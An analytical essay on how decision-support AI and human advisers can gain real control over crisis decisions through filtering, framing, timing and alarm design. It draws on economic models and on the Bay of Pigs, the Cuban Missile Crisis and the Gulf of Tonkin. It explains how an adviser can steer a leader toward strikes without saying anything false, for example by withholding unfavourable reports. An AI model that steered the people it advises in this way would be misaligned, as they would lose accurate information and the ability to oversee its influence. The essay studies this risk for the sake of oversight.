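# How decision-support AI could shape crisis choices without holding formal authority

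## How an adviser without authority can decide the outcome

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or summarises information, or recommends options, while a person makes the decision. Such systems have existed since the 1970s. The early ones followed rules that programmers wrote. Recent ones learn from data, and many use language models, the technology behind chatbots. An AI adviser is a system of this newer kind that informs or advises officials or commanders.

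An AI adviser lacks formal authority, which is the recognised right to make a decision, such as ordering an air strike or calling one off. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds that right. Human advisers have always had some real authority, because most of what rulers know comes from their staff's reports.

A crisis tends to widen the gap between the right to decide and control of the outcome. High stakes push the decision up to a president or prime minister, who is further from the facts than almost anyone else in government. The facts are uncertain, so they need interpreting, usually by specialists. A leader with forty minutes to decide cannot check them herself, so she depends on other people, and now on software, for nearly everything she believes about the situation.

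### From sensor to order

A hypothetical standoff between two states over a disputed border shows where an adviser can influence a decision. One state's antenna picks up radio traffic from the other's missile brigade because a collection manager pointed it there last month. Nobody pointed an antenna at the neighbouring brigade, whose radio traffic would have revealed an exercise. Filtering, the choice of which information to pass on or leave out, has begun before any analyst starts work.

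The analyst translating the traffic finds a verb that could mean "deploy" or "take up practice positions", and she writes "probably deploying". This is framing, which means choosing the words, comparisons, probabilities and options used to present a situation. An editor then cuts her page to two lines for the morning summary and drops her remark that the brigade did the same thing last spring. The cut filters what the leader sees, and it also changes the frame, because the remark was the only comparison that made the movement look ordinary.

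At nine o'clock the national security adviser briefs the leader. He lists the brigade first among eleven items and gives a 30% chance of attack. He could just as truthfully have given a 70% chance of no attack. He offers three options, a strike on the launchers, a full invasion or doing nothing, and adds that the aircraft must leave by ten. The intercept is already seven hours old, and one hour remains. The leader orders the strike without being able to ask for a second opinion because of timing, the choice of when information arrives and how long remains to act on it.

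Every document in this chain is accurate, and the official record will correctly show that the leader decided. But an adviser can mislead without saying anything false. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to march against the Persians. The oracle answered that he would destroy a great empire, so he marched, and he destroyed his own.

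### When a superior overrules and when she does not

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) is the standard account of how one person can hold the right to decide while another controls the decision. It was written about firms, but the mechanism is general. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates. Some would do damage, so a superior who knows nothing will not pick one at random. Both investigate. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. The subordinate then makes a recommendation.

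If the superior has learned the facts, she chooses the option she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate has learned them, she approves his proposal, because the option he prefers is on average better for her than doing nothing. If neither has learned them, nothing happens. The superior therefore has real authority with probability E, her chance of learning the facts, and the subordinate has it with probability (1 − E) × e, where e is his chance of learning them. Suppose a leader learns the facts herself in 60% of ordinary decisions and her intelligence agency does so in 90%. The agency then controls 36% of the outcomes. If a crisis cuts the leader's figure to 20% and the agency's stays at 90%, the agency controls 72%, with no change in formal authority.

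Relying on a well-informed adviser does the leader little harm as long as the adviser wants roughly what she wants. Aghion and Tirole call this agreement congruence, written α, and define it as the share of her best possible result that she can expect from the adviser's preferred option. Her expected result, as a fraction of the best, is E + (1 − E) × e × α, before any deduction for her own effort. With the crisis figures, she gets 85% of her best result if α is 0.9 and 42% if it is 0.3.

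A superior can always reverse a subordinate, and in this model she does so when she has learned enough to know that she prefers another option. Aghion and Tirole describe a weaker power of hers in a footnote. If one of the options would be a disaster for her, she can refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate shows evidence that it is not the disastrous one, even if she doesn't know which one that is. This works only with "hard" information, which she can verify once she has it, such as a photograph of empty launch pads but not an analyst's feel for a general's intentions.

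Urgency further increases the adviser's influence. Aghion and Tirole model a superior who can start checking a proposal only once she receives it. Each hour of checking gives her some chance of catching a bad proposal, but if the proposal is good, she loses an hour of its benefits. The shorter the time before the proposal becomes worthless, the less she checks and the more likely she is to approve it unexamined. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she does not check at all. A subordinate whose interests differ from hers may therefore gain by submitting his proposal late. Aghion and Tirole also note, without formalising the point, that a superior who understands this tactic can treat lateness as a warning and check more carefully.

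A subordinate may also hold early information that would make the leader's own investigation easier. In the model, he shares it only if an informed leader's choice would give him a share of what he wants greater than e, his own chance of learning the facts. An agency that finds the answer 90% of the time would share its early information only if the leader's preferred option gave it more than 90% of what it wants. The best-informed agencies thus have the least reason to help anyone check their work, unless they and the leader agree almost completely. Subordinates also stop looking for information if a superior intervenes constantly, so a leader who wants them to show initiative has to accept some loss of control.

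Not all of this applies to war. In the urgency model, the only cost of delay is forgone profit. In a crisis, delay may lead to the loss of a city or give the other side time to back down, and the leader often does not know which. Real authority is also hard to measure. Counting how often leaders overrule their advisers can mislead because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, subordinates drop proposals they expect to be rejected. If a leader never overrules her staff, they may be controlling her decisions, or they may have learned what she will accept.

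Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, applies a related distinction to a machine in the subordinate's role. A strategist, human or AI, either controls a decision or can only recommend one, which the responsible manager follows with some probability ρ, the "agreement parameter". If the strategist's judgement is right with probability s and the manager's with probability m, the choice is right with probability s when the strategist has control and ρs + (1 − ρ)m when the strategist only advises. For example, software might be right 90% of the time and an official 60% of the time. If the official follows the software in four cases out of ten, the choice is right 72% of the time, and giving the software formal control would add 18 percentage points. If he follows it in nine cases out of ten, the choice is right 87% of the time, and formal control would add only three points.

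Gans writes in the abstract of the revised paper that "credibility substitutes for control". An AI whose workings people can follow earns their agreement and can guide them by influence, while an opaque one needs formal authority before its expertise has much effect. The full model also includes the value of coordinating several decisions, and the substitution still holds there wherever the strategist's intervention is useful at all. Gans calls the exercise a thought experiment. It assumes that AI is credible where data is plentiful and success is clearly measured, and that people are credible in novel and ambiguous situations. Gans acknowledges that this assumption extrapolates from stereotypes about people and machines.

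A crisis has little precedent and belongs on the ambiguous side of that line, but officials may still follow an AI adviser often. Nothing in the formula ties ρ to accuracy, and officials may follow a recommendation because it arrived first, because it looks precise, or because they have only ten minutes to decide. If the software has a 50% chance of being right, the official has a 70% chance, and officials still follow the software nine times in ten, the combined accuracy falls to 52%, almost the same as the software's own, even though the software has no formal authority.

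### An honest alarm that doubles the strikes

The leader in Aghion and Tirole's model defers to her adviser because she has not learned the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that an adviser can sway even a leader who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the adviser is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants justice. The numbers in that example also fit a leader who must decide whether to strike first.

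Suppose that in 30% of crises of a certain kind, the adversary is about to attack. The leader considers a mistaken strike and a missed attack equally bad, so she strikes if she thinks the chance of attack is at least 50%. With no further information she never strikes, and with perfect information she strikes only when an attack is coming, which is 30% of the time. Her adviser wants her to strike every time. He cannot lie to her, but he can design the alarm that warns her of an attack, and she knows its design.

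Under his best design, the alarm sounds whenever an attack is coming and in 3/7 of the cases when none is. In a hundred crises, it sounds for all 30 real attacks and in 30 of the 70 other cases. The leader knows that half of these 60 alarms are false, so each time she hears one she puts the chance of attack at exactly 50% and strikes. She therefore strikes in 60 of the hundred crises, twice as many as she would with perfect information.

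Her reasoning is sound. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30% she started with. They do, because she puts the chance of an attack at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%. The adviser gets her to act as often as the rule allows by leaving her certain that no attack is coming when the alarm is silent and just barely willing to act when it sounds. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both features appear quite generally in designs of this kind.

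The leader gains nothing from the adviser. Without him, she would have taken no action in all 100 crises and been wrong in the 30 where the adversary attacked. With him, she is still wrong 30 times, but now by striking an adversary who had no intention of attacking.

A more cautious leader is harder to persuade. The adviser's alarm can make her strike with a probability of at most the prior probability of an attack divided by her threshold, as long as the prior is the smaller number. If she must be 75% sure of an attack before striking, which means treating a mistaken strike as three times as bad as a missed attack, the adviser must cut false alarms to one in seven of the quiet cases. In a hundred crises, that makes ten false alarms and 30 true ones, so she strikes in 40% of crises, still more than the 30% in which an attack is coming.

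The same device can also prevent a strike. Suppose the prior chance of attack is 60%, so the leader with the 50% threshold would strike by default, and the adviser wants to avoid a strike even if an attack is coming. He designs an all-clear that appears in every quiet case and in two-thirds of the cases in which an attack is coming. In a hundred crises, that produces 80 all-clears, half of them false, so each all-clear leaves the leader at exactly 50%. If she defers to the adviser at that point, she strikes only in the 20 crises without an all-clear. An adviser gains nothing from the device when the leader would already do what he wants by default. In the original case, with its 30% prior, an adviser who opposed a strike would do best to provide no alarm.

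These results rest on strong assumptions. The leader and the adviser must agree on the prior. The leader must know the alarm's error rates, have no other source, and go along with the adviser when the odds are even. Most importantly, the adviser must commit to a rule in advance and be unable to hide or alter what it produces. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic where the law requires disclosure, as when American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused, or where researchers must register a drug trial before enrolling patients. They also show that an adviser with less power to commit can never do better than in their model, so 60% is an upper limit.

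Human advisers in a crisis seldom make this kind of commitment. Software comes closer, since its developers set the threshold beforehand and the program applies the same threshold to every case. Even developers who don't want a war can arrive at the same 3/7 if they fear a missed attack far more than a false alarm and tune the software accordingly.

### Four reports out of ten

An adviser can filter reports without committing to a rule in advance, by deciding whether to forward each one as it arrives. Suppose the prior probability of an attack is still 30%, and ten reports arrive from independent sources, each with a 60% chance of being correct. Four indicate an attack and six indicate none. The adviser forwards only the four that indicate an attack.

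The starting odds of an attack are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. A report that points to attack is 1.5 times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not (0.6 against 0.4), so each such report multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each report pointing the other way divides them by 1.5. If the leader reads only the four reports that point to attack, the odds rise to 2.17, a probability of about 68%. If she reads all ten, the six that point the other way bring the odds down to 0.19, or 16%. All the reports are authentic, but with a 50% threshold she strikes in the first case and holds back in the second.

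| Reports that reach the leader | What she assumes about the rest | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | Nothing is missing | 16% |
| The four for attack | No others exist | 68% |
| The six against | No others exist | 4% |
| The four for attack | Six more exist, and the adviser held them back | 16% |
| The four for attack | Even odds that four or ten reports existed | 27% |

The same ten reports can thus support any belief between 4% and 68%, depending on who chooses. American signals intelligence officers did something close to this in 1964, when they left most of the relevant intercepts out of their reporting on a supposed attack in the Gulf of Tonkin. (Signals intelligence is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and electronic emissions.)

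The figure of 68% assumes that the four reports come from independent sources and that the leader believes they are the only ones. If all four trace back to a single defector, they count as one report, and even a trusting leader should raise her estimate only to 39%. A suspicious leader who knows that ten reports came in, and that her adviser forwards only those that favour a strike, can infer that the other six pointed away from attack. That brings her back to 16% without having read them. If she instead thinks it equally likely that there were four reports or ten, and has no reason to link that number to the adversary's plans, receiving these four should leave her at 27%, slightly below where she began. If she knows that ten reports exist and such an adviser forwards none, she can infer that all ten pointed away from attack, and the probability drops below 1%.

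Economists call this kind of reasoning unravelling. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes the version for companies, which goes back to the economist Paul Milgrom. The firm with the best news publishes it. Investors conclude that any silent firm has something worse, so the firm with the second-best news publishes too, and so on until every firm has disclosed. An adviser facing a leader who reasons this way gains nothing by holding reports back. *Silence is Safest* examines one case where the argument fails, when the sender does not know what the audience wants to hear. The argument also fails when the leader cannot tell an adviser who is withholding reports from one who has none, which is usually the case in a crisis because she rarely knows how many reports came in.

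Laboratory evidence suggests that many people would miss the inference even if they did know. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had senders decide whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were too trusting about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Leaders seldom get such feedback, since few face the same crisis twice.

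*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) describes the experiment that most closely matches the ten reports. A computer drew six numbers from a set running from 50 to 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other numbers on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three, and it left out the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it before starting. For example, someone who sees 150, 130, 110 and 110 can infer that the two missing numbers are below 100. Numbers below 100 in the set average 70, so the best estimate is about 107. Someone who averages only the numbers on the screen answers 125.

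Enke found that among participants who followed a stable method, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them. A control group saw the same information with stand-ins for the missing numbers on the screen, and its estimates differed clearly from those of the people who had to infer them. People neglected the missing numbers more because they didn't think of them than because the correction was hard. They did so more often when the arithmetic was more complicated, even where working out a missing number was no harder. A one-line reminder to think about the numbers not shown cut the neglect by about half.

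*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong neglect of the same type in an investment game in which people learned from others' results. None of these participants was a head of government with a skeptical staff, and the stakes were small. Still, Enke's two findings apply fairly directly to crises. A leader in a crisis has many other calculations to make, and a briefing slide could easily state how many reports the staff had left out.

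### What AI advisers do today

Software can now perform most of the steps between collecting information and issuing an order. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military systems by what they do and places decision support along the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a description of combat decisions by the American colonel John Boyd. In the observing and orienting phases, software recognises tanks and aircraft in live images, searches radio traffic and social media, and combines the results into one picture. In the deciding phase, it generates and ranks courses of action. Vendors also advertise language models for drafting the briefing. Probasco and colleagues reviewed mostly American products and found vendors and officials proposing uses that ranged from mapping enemy units to forecasting political instability. The researchers distinguish decision support from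 the physical control of drones or missiles, and note that a single product often covers situational awareness, planning and prediction.

MetaConstellation, a commercial system from the American software company Palantir, includes most of the mechanisms described above. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors, ship transponders and social media. Palantir says the system notifies users when the data meet conditions they have set, and answers questions in plain English. Each notification condition is an alarm rule of the sort that Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse, and each answer is a summary that leaves something out. Other systems, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, rank possible targets. Users look first at the top of such a list, and may not reach the bottom when time is short.

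In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that this already shifts control. They write that as software takes over prioritising, filtering and structuring choices before a person considers them, the person keeps the authority to decide but has less time to reflect because of the pace of operations. They add that users question the system less as it performs well. The essay reports no measurements, so its account of how users change is a hypothesis, though Aghion and Tirole's result on urgency makes it plausible.

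Software can select reports for a leader without hiding the rest. A program that forwards four reports can show that it found ten and link to the other six, which a tired editor will not always do. The American intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, runs a project called REASON to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. Software can also save time early in the chain, giving the leader more time to think. Whether it does depends on how an organisation sets it up and whether the adversary is speeding up too.

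An adviser's influence also depends on how people respond to its advice. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Wood and colleagues list it, along with framing effects, among the main objections to AI decision support. Probasco and colleagues worry that when a system converses in ordinary language, its operator may treat it as a companion and use it for untested tasks. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting good advice from a machine. The same officer may show both, trusting the system until it fails in public and ignoring it afterwards.

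Reliance on a faulty system leads to errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. The alarm with the 3/7 rule produces only errors of commission, with 30 mistaken strikes in 100 crises. The all-clear designed for restraint produces only errors of omission, with 40 of 60 attacks arriving without warning. A leader who starts ignoring alarms because she is tired of false ones may not be showing algorithm aversion. If half the alarms are false, and she regards both kinds of mistake as equally bad, she loses nothing by ignoring them all. If nine in ten are true, ignoring them exposes her to nine attacks for every mistaken strike she avoids.

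## Cuba, 1961 and 1962: what President Kennedy was told, and when

### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, the CIA was already training Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and bring down Fidel Castro. In early February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, evaluated the plan for the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. In the last of their seventeen conclusions, they gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success" (State Department, *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*).

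The other sixteen contain many conditions. The Chiefs expected the landing itself to succeed against light opposition, but thought ultimate success needed either a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. Without either, they expected the Cuban army to eventually crush the beachhead. The army had 32,000 men, including police, and at least 200,000 militia behind it, against about 826 exile ground troops. Only 18 of the exiles had logistic duties, and none of the rifle companies had practised landing from the sea. The Chiefs' staff knew the exiles' fighting quality only from second- and third-hand reports.

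Brigadier General David Gray, who led the team that drafted the evaluation, later told the journalist Peter Wyden, whose history of the invasion appeared in 1979, that "fair" had meant about three chances in ten. Gray was speaking long after the event and had reason to distance himself from a disaster. Still, the conditions the Chiefs listed are more consistent with a 30% chance of success than with anything above even odds.

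The meaning changed again when the assessment reached Kennedy. According to White House minutes of 8 February, Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the operation, told him that the Chiefs saw a fair chance of success, and defined success as surviving, holding ground and attracting growing support. That is much easier to achieve than overthrowing Castro. CIA planners had used a similar definition on 30 January, according to a chronology kept by the A-Mark Foundation. They rated the likelihood of success "very high", meaning that the force could hold the area long enough to bring in a provisional government. Also on 8 February, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote to Kennedy that the Defense Department and the CIA were now quite enthusiastic. A president who wanted better than even odds would have refused a 30% chance, but neither Bissell nor Bundy gave Kennedy a number.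 Intelligence agencies have since adopted standard probability terms to prevent such misreadings.

Kennedy also heard little about some of the plan's assumptions. The Chiefs thought the invasion would probably get considerable local support. A week earlier Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, had sent the agency's director, Allen Dulles, a paper arguing that Castro's position would grow stronger and that Cubans were not eager to rise. As the A-Mark Foundation chronology notes, Kent's board did not know about the invasion, so the analysts best placed to judge the chance of an uprising never reviewed the plan that depended on one. Bissell himself had largely stopped counting on an uprising. In *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a teaching case, he recalls deciding by mid-November 1960 to rely only slightly on any Cuban resistance.

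That left reinforcements, which in practice meant American troops, and Kennedy had ruled those out. Dulles admitted years later, in private notes, that he had expected the president to relent rather than let the invasion fail, and that he had avoided pressing him on it. The escape route was also a problem. The Chiefs had evaluated a landing near the city of Trinidad, beside mountains where beaten invaders could join guerrillas. In March Kennedy asked for a quieter landing, and the CIA moved it to the Bay of Pigs, some 80 miles away across swamp. Kennedy still believed that survivors could reach the mountains. The exiles landed on 17 April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

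Advisers' influence is only part of the explanation for Kennedy's decision. According to the A-Mark Foundation, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy directly on 25 January that the exile force was not strong enough. Kennedy himself asked for the change of landing site, and on the eve of the landing he cancelled a second round of air strikes. Much of the evidence also comes from people defending themselves. The College of Wooster notes that Lemnitzer's narrative of the operation stresses that the Chiefs never explicitly said the invasion would succeed. The CIA's inspector general wrote a report that was harsher on his own agency, but according to the National Security Archive (2026), the next CIA director, John McCone, burned most of its 20 copies to keep it from critics.

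### The night of 15 October 1962

Eighteen months later, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba, but the news reached him late for two separate reasons.

A longer delay, which gets less attention, began on 10 September, when Bundy and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, barred U-2 spy planes from flying directly over Cuba because they feared an incident, according to notes published by the National Security Archive. Planes kept taking pictures from safer routes, but none photographed the missile sites until 14 October, nearly five weeks later. Officials were still arguing about the gap the following March. *Memorandum from U. Alexis Johnson to Rusk, March 13* records McCone's view that Rusk could fairly say nobody had warned him his restrictions might cause a delay. The restrictions filtered what the president could be told by limiting what was collected, though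 apparently nobody meant to mislead him.

The second delay lasted one night. Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recorded the sequence for the CIA (1962). At 5:30 p.m. on 15 October, he found a group of photo analysts waiting at his office, who all agreed that they had identified a missile base. He told his acting director, who expected to see Bundy at dinner and tell him there. At about 9:30 the analysts confirmed the type of missile, and Cline told them to finish a written report for the morning. A few minutes later he decided that it was a mistake to wait and telephoned Bundy, who had not heard the news. Cline puts the call at about ten o'clock, but an internal CIA history puts it at nine.

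Bundy let Kennedy sleep and waited until morning to give him the report. Arthur Schlesinger (1965), in *A Thousand Days, Part 5 Cuba*, explains that Kennedy would want to see the photographs and their interpretation before believing the report, that getting them ready would take all night, and that Bundy thought a night's sleep was the best preparation for what was coming. Schlesinger was a White House aide, but he learned of the crisis only days later, so his account is second-hand. He puts the call at 8:30. Bundy gave the same reasons in a memorandum he wrote for Kennedy in 1963, and added that a hurried meeting that night might have given the secret away.

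Bundy told Kennedy at 8:45 the next morning, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. Accounts of the timing differ, but he had held the news for between eleven and twelve hours. American officials estimated that week that the missiles would be ready in about ten days, so the wait took roughly 5% of the time available, and it allowed a much better briefing. But Bundy could not have known how much time there was when he chose to wait. Even the next morning, the CIA found it hard to say whether any of the missiles were already operational, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* (1962).

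### From air strike to blockade

Kennedy secretly taped the first meeting, which began at 11:45 on Tuesday 16 October. According to the foreword to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962), all such transcripts are imperfect, and several speakers are hard to identify. The argument is still clear enough to follow. In the library's transcript, Rusk offers two broad options: a quick strike without warning, or a build-up of pressure that would give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down.

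McNamara then asked the group to accept two premises. Any air strike had to come before the missiles became operational, and it had to hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear storage sites as well as the missiles. He expected two or three thousand Cuban casualties. Bundy questioned whether the strike had to cover the whole air complex, and argued that hitting only the missiles had a political advantage. A speaker who was probably McNamara replied that several hundred sorties would look like the start of an invasion, so the group might as well consider invading. Within an hour, the premises had turned a small option into a very large one. At this stage, the group was considering a naval blockade only as a follow-up to an air strike.

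Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, asked for more alternatives between bombing and doing nothing. On Wednesday, while the president was campaigning in Connecticut (Naftali, Zelikow and May 2001), McNamara argued for a blockade as a course in its own right. It would stop further weapons from arriving and leave every other option open. By Thursday the supporters of a strike had good counterarguments. A blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba or stop work on the sites. Even so, Schlesinger reports that a majority was leaning towards the blockade by the end of that day, and the president ordered preparations for it in the evening.

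On Friday the president left to campaign again, and several advisers promptly reopened the case for a strike. Robert Kennedy said that a surprise attack on a small country would be another Pearl Harbor, and most participants later remembered his speech as the turning point. The group then split up to write out both courses in full, and when it met again that afternoon it leaned towards the blockade. Opinions were not firmly settled, though. *The New York Review of Books* quotes Robert Kennedy's recollection that several men moved from supporting an air attack to supporting no action at all within a single meeting. It also reports that Bundy came round to a strike. He may have been keeping that option open for the president, since in an interview summarised by Digital Commonwealth he describes his role as making sure that all sides were considered. Scholars call a similar approach multiple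 advocacy.

According to the National Security Council (1962) minutes, the formal meeting on Saturday ran from 2:30 to 5:10 p.m. A straw vote went eleven to six for the blockade, and Kennedy told everyone to prepare for it. By then it had been renamed a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war.

Kennedy heard the Air Force's estimate in detail only on Sunday. McNamara's notes record that General Walter Sweeney, whose Tactical Air Command would have carried out the strike, was confident of success but did not expect to destroy every known missile. General Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the best they could offer was to destroy 90% of the known missiles. The CIA thought there were about 48 missiles on the island and had located about 30. Destroying 90% of those 30 would have left around 21 of the 48, or 44%. The generals were candid about this, and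 Taylor had already said on Tuesday that a strike would "never be a 100 percent". Schlesinger writes that the conversation satisfied Kennedy that a strike would be a mistake. Kennedy had ordered the quarantine the day before, so the estimate confirmed a choice he had already made.

### Would a decision on the first day have been a strike?

President Kennedy told television interviewers in December 1962 that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act within 24 hours. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) similarly recalled feeling early on that an air strike could be the only course. If they were right, the week of secrecy mattered more than any single adviser's recommendation.

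The Tuesday morning transcript strongly supports this claim. Taylor wanted a surprise attack. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, thought a quick strike was less likely to provoke the Soviet Union than a slow public build-up. Vice President Lyndon Johnson would rather take the missiles out than talk about them. Towards the end, Kennedy reviewed the options and said of the narrowest strike, "We're certainly going to do number one."

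Kennedy was not giving an order, however. Moments earlier he had spoken of other preparations "if we decide to do that". When Bundy asked whether he had definitely ruled out a political track, someone, probably Taylor, answered that they would develop both. McNamara thought political action should almost certainly come before military action. The generals could have attacked within hours if they had to, but they wanted several days and better photographs.

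A deadline at noon on Tuesday would very likely have produced a strike, but one at midnight might not have. By that evening, McNamara had raised the blockade as an alternative, and the group had begun to ask what the missiles changed. In the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the historian Barton Bernstein relates that on the tapes McNamara, Bundy and the president agreed that the missiles did not realistically increase the military threat. This weakened the main reason for acting quickly.

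The transcripts deserve more weight than the memoirs because the participants' recollections are not independent of each other. Six of them published a joint essay on the crisis in 1982, and Rusk recalls in *Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk and Thomas J. Schoenbaum* (Dean Rusk Oral History Collection, 1985) that Bundy took the lead in drafting it. The transcripts can't show what Kennedy would have done if someone had set a deadline. More recently, researchers have imposed deadlines in simulated crises to study how they affect decisions.

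### What an adviser's office predicts

One week in 1962 is too little evidence to tell whether advisers usually supply different facts or simply push different policies. The political scientist Graham Allison argued for the second view in his analysis of the missile crisis, using the line "where you stand depends on where you sit". On this view, diplomats would favour diplomacy and defence officials would favour force because each serves their own department.

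Robert Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, tested this on what American advisers told presidents. He collected records from 61 occasions between the Eisenhower and Carter administrations when a president considered using force, and kept only memos to the president and meetings the president attended. This gave him 5,404 speech acts, each an uninterrupted statement by one person, from 176 speakers in 382 documents. He hand-labelled 475 passages as military (weapons, numbers and positions of forces) or political (an adversary's domestic support, its resolve, and the difficulty of turning victory into a settlement). He then trained a simple statistical classifier on these labels, which was 88% accurate in checks. He measured uncertainty by counting words from a list of 96, such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". He judged by hand whether the State Department or the Pentagon's civilians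 took the more aggressive position in each crisis.

State Department officials were about 60% more likely than other advisers to give mainly political information, a difference of 22 percentage points, give or take 16. This result weakens and loses statistical significance when all offices are compared within the same crisis. It holds when State is compared with the Pentagon alone. Military and civilian defence officials gave mainly political information in 21% of cases, and State officials did so more than twice as often.

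State Department officials also sounded less sure. Words expressing uncertainty made up 5.6% of their advice and 5.0% of everyone else's, a relative gap of 12%, plus or minus 11 percentage points. Among officials speaking on their own specialities, the gap between State and the Pentagon was 38%. During the Dominican crisis of 1965, for example, defence officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, while a senior diplomat warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were still unclear.

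Schub found almost no sign of the policy differences that Allison's line predicts. The two departments took similar positions in nearly half the crises. Pentagon civilians were more aggressive in 30% (about 18 crises) and State in 25% (about 15). Schub's explanation is that presidents choose their advisers, watch them closely in a crisis and can dismiss them, which leaves little room for departmental interests.

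A president who listens to only some departments may therefore get a skewed picture even when everyone is being honest. The Bay of Pigs fits this well. Its success depended on Cuban politics, which was outside the Chiefs' expertise, yet they predicted local support with some confidence. Schub measured what presidents were told, not how it affected their decisions. His word list also doesn't distinguish justified doubts from evasive ones. And because the departments disagreed in so few crises, he could have missed a modest difference in hawkishness.

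Departmental averages would also miss an individual adviser who manipulates the process for his own reasons. Zeev Maoz's *Framing the National Interest* (1990) describes how a member of a small group can get his way by controlling which options colleagues see and in what order. In the "salami tactic", he divides a course they would reject into steps small enough for them to approve one at a time. *Political Manipulation within the Small Group* (1997), by Paul Hoyt and Jean Garrison, examines how Jimmy Carter's foreign policy advisers competed by influencing who attended meetings, controlling agendas and options, and working on personal relationships. Both works rely on case studies, which are good evidence that advisers do these things but poor evidence of how often they succeed. Manipulation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary argument. McNamara's two propositions fixed the size of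 the air strike before anyone had debated it, but he stated them openly and Bundy challenged them immediately.

### Where Kennedy controlled the process himself

In October 1962 the president did much of the filtering himself. On the first day he decided that nobody else in the State Department should be told except two named Soviet specialists. If Schub is right about where political information comes from, this secrecy limited how much of it reached the president, although one of the two specialists, Llewellyn Thompson, joined the group and stayed in it throughout.

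Kennedy also questioned what he was shown. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, shows him asking at the Tuesday evening meeting whether a map of the missiles' range was based on the new evidence, and learning that it was drawn earlier. On 25 October, after hearing rumours that the CIA had withheld the photographs for days, he telephoned Cline and asked for the facts. He stayed away from some of the group's meetings, which Robert Kennedy said was to let people talk more freely. He then depended on reports from his brother, who was not neutral about the air strike.

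The president had ordered preparations for the blockade two days before the straw vote. When he told congressional leaders his plan on Monday 22 October, Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright urged an invasion instead. He listened politely but did not change his plan. After a week of argument, he had become the informed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, which he could not have been on the first morning.

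By the end of the missile crisis, Kennedy knew more than most of his advisers. On 27 October 1962 he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey if the Soviets withdrew theirs from Cuba, and he told only a few advisers. The public story was that he had cleverly accepted an earlier, milder letter from Khrushchev and ignored a later one that demanded the trade. According to a History News Network article based on the White House tapes, participants invented this story to conceal the deal.

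## The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964: the intercepts that were left out

On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported that torpedo boats were attacking them, but no attack took place. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes in response, and on 10 August he signed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution. According to a State Department *Editorial Note*, it authorised him to take any necessary steps, including armed force, to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression. The resolution gave him legal cover for the Vietnam War.

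The evidence that persuaded his officials came largely from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the agency, reviewed its files for *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (2001), an article in a classified journal. He concluded that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging two damaged boats, and that the NSA had omitted most of the intercepts showing this from its summaries. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005) recounts that senior officials tried to keep the article secret, reportedly because they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq. The NSA released the article in late 2005.

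### A real attack and a false one

In the summer of 1964 the destroyer *Maddox* was patrolling the coast of North Vietnam with a van of eavesdropping equipment lashed to its deck. South Vietnamese commandos were raiding the same coast under a secret programme that Americans had planned, and on the night of 30 July they shelled the island of Hon Me. On the morning of 2 August the NSA warned American commands that the North Vietnamese might react to the patrol more severely than usual, but it did not send the warning to the *Maddox*. Marines at a listening post in Phu Bai, South Vietnam, warned the ship after intercepting a message about torpedoes shortly before noon.

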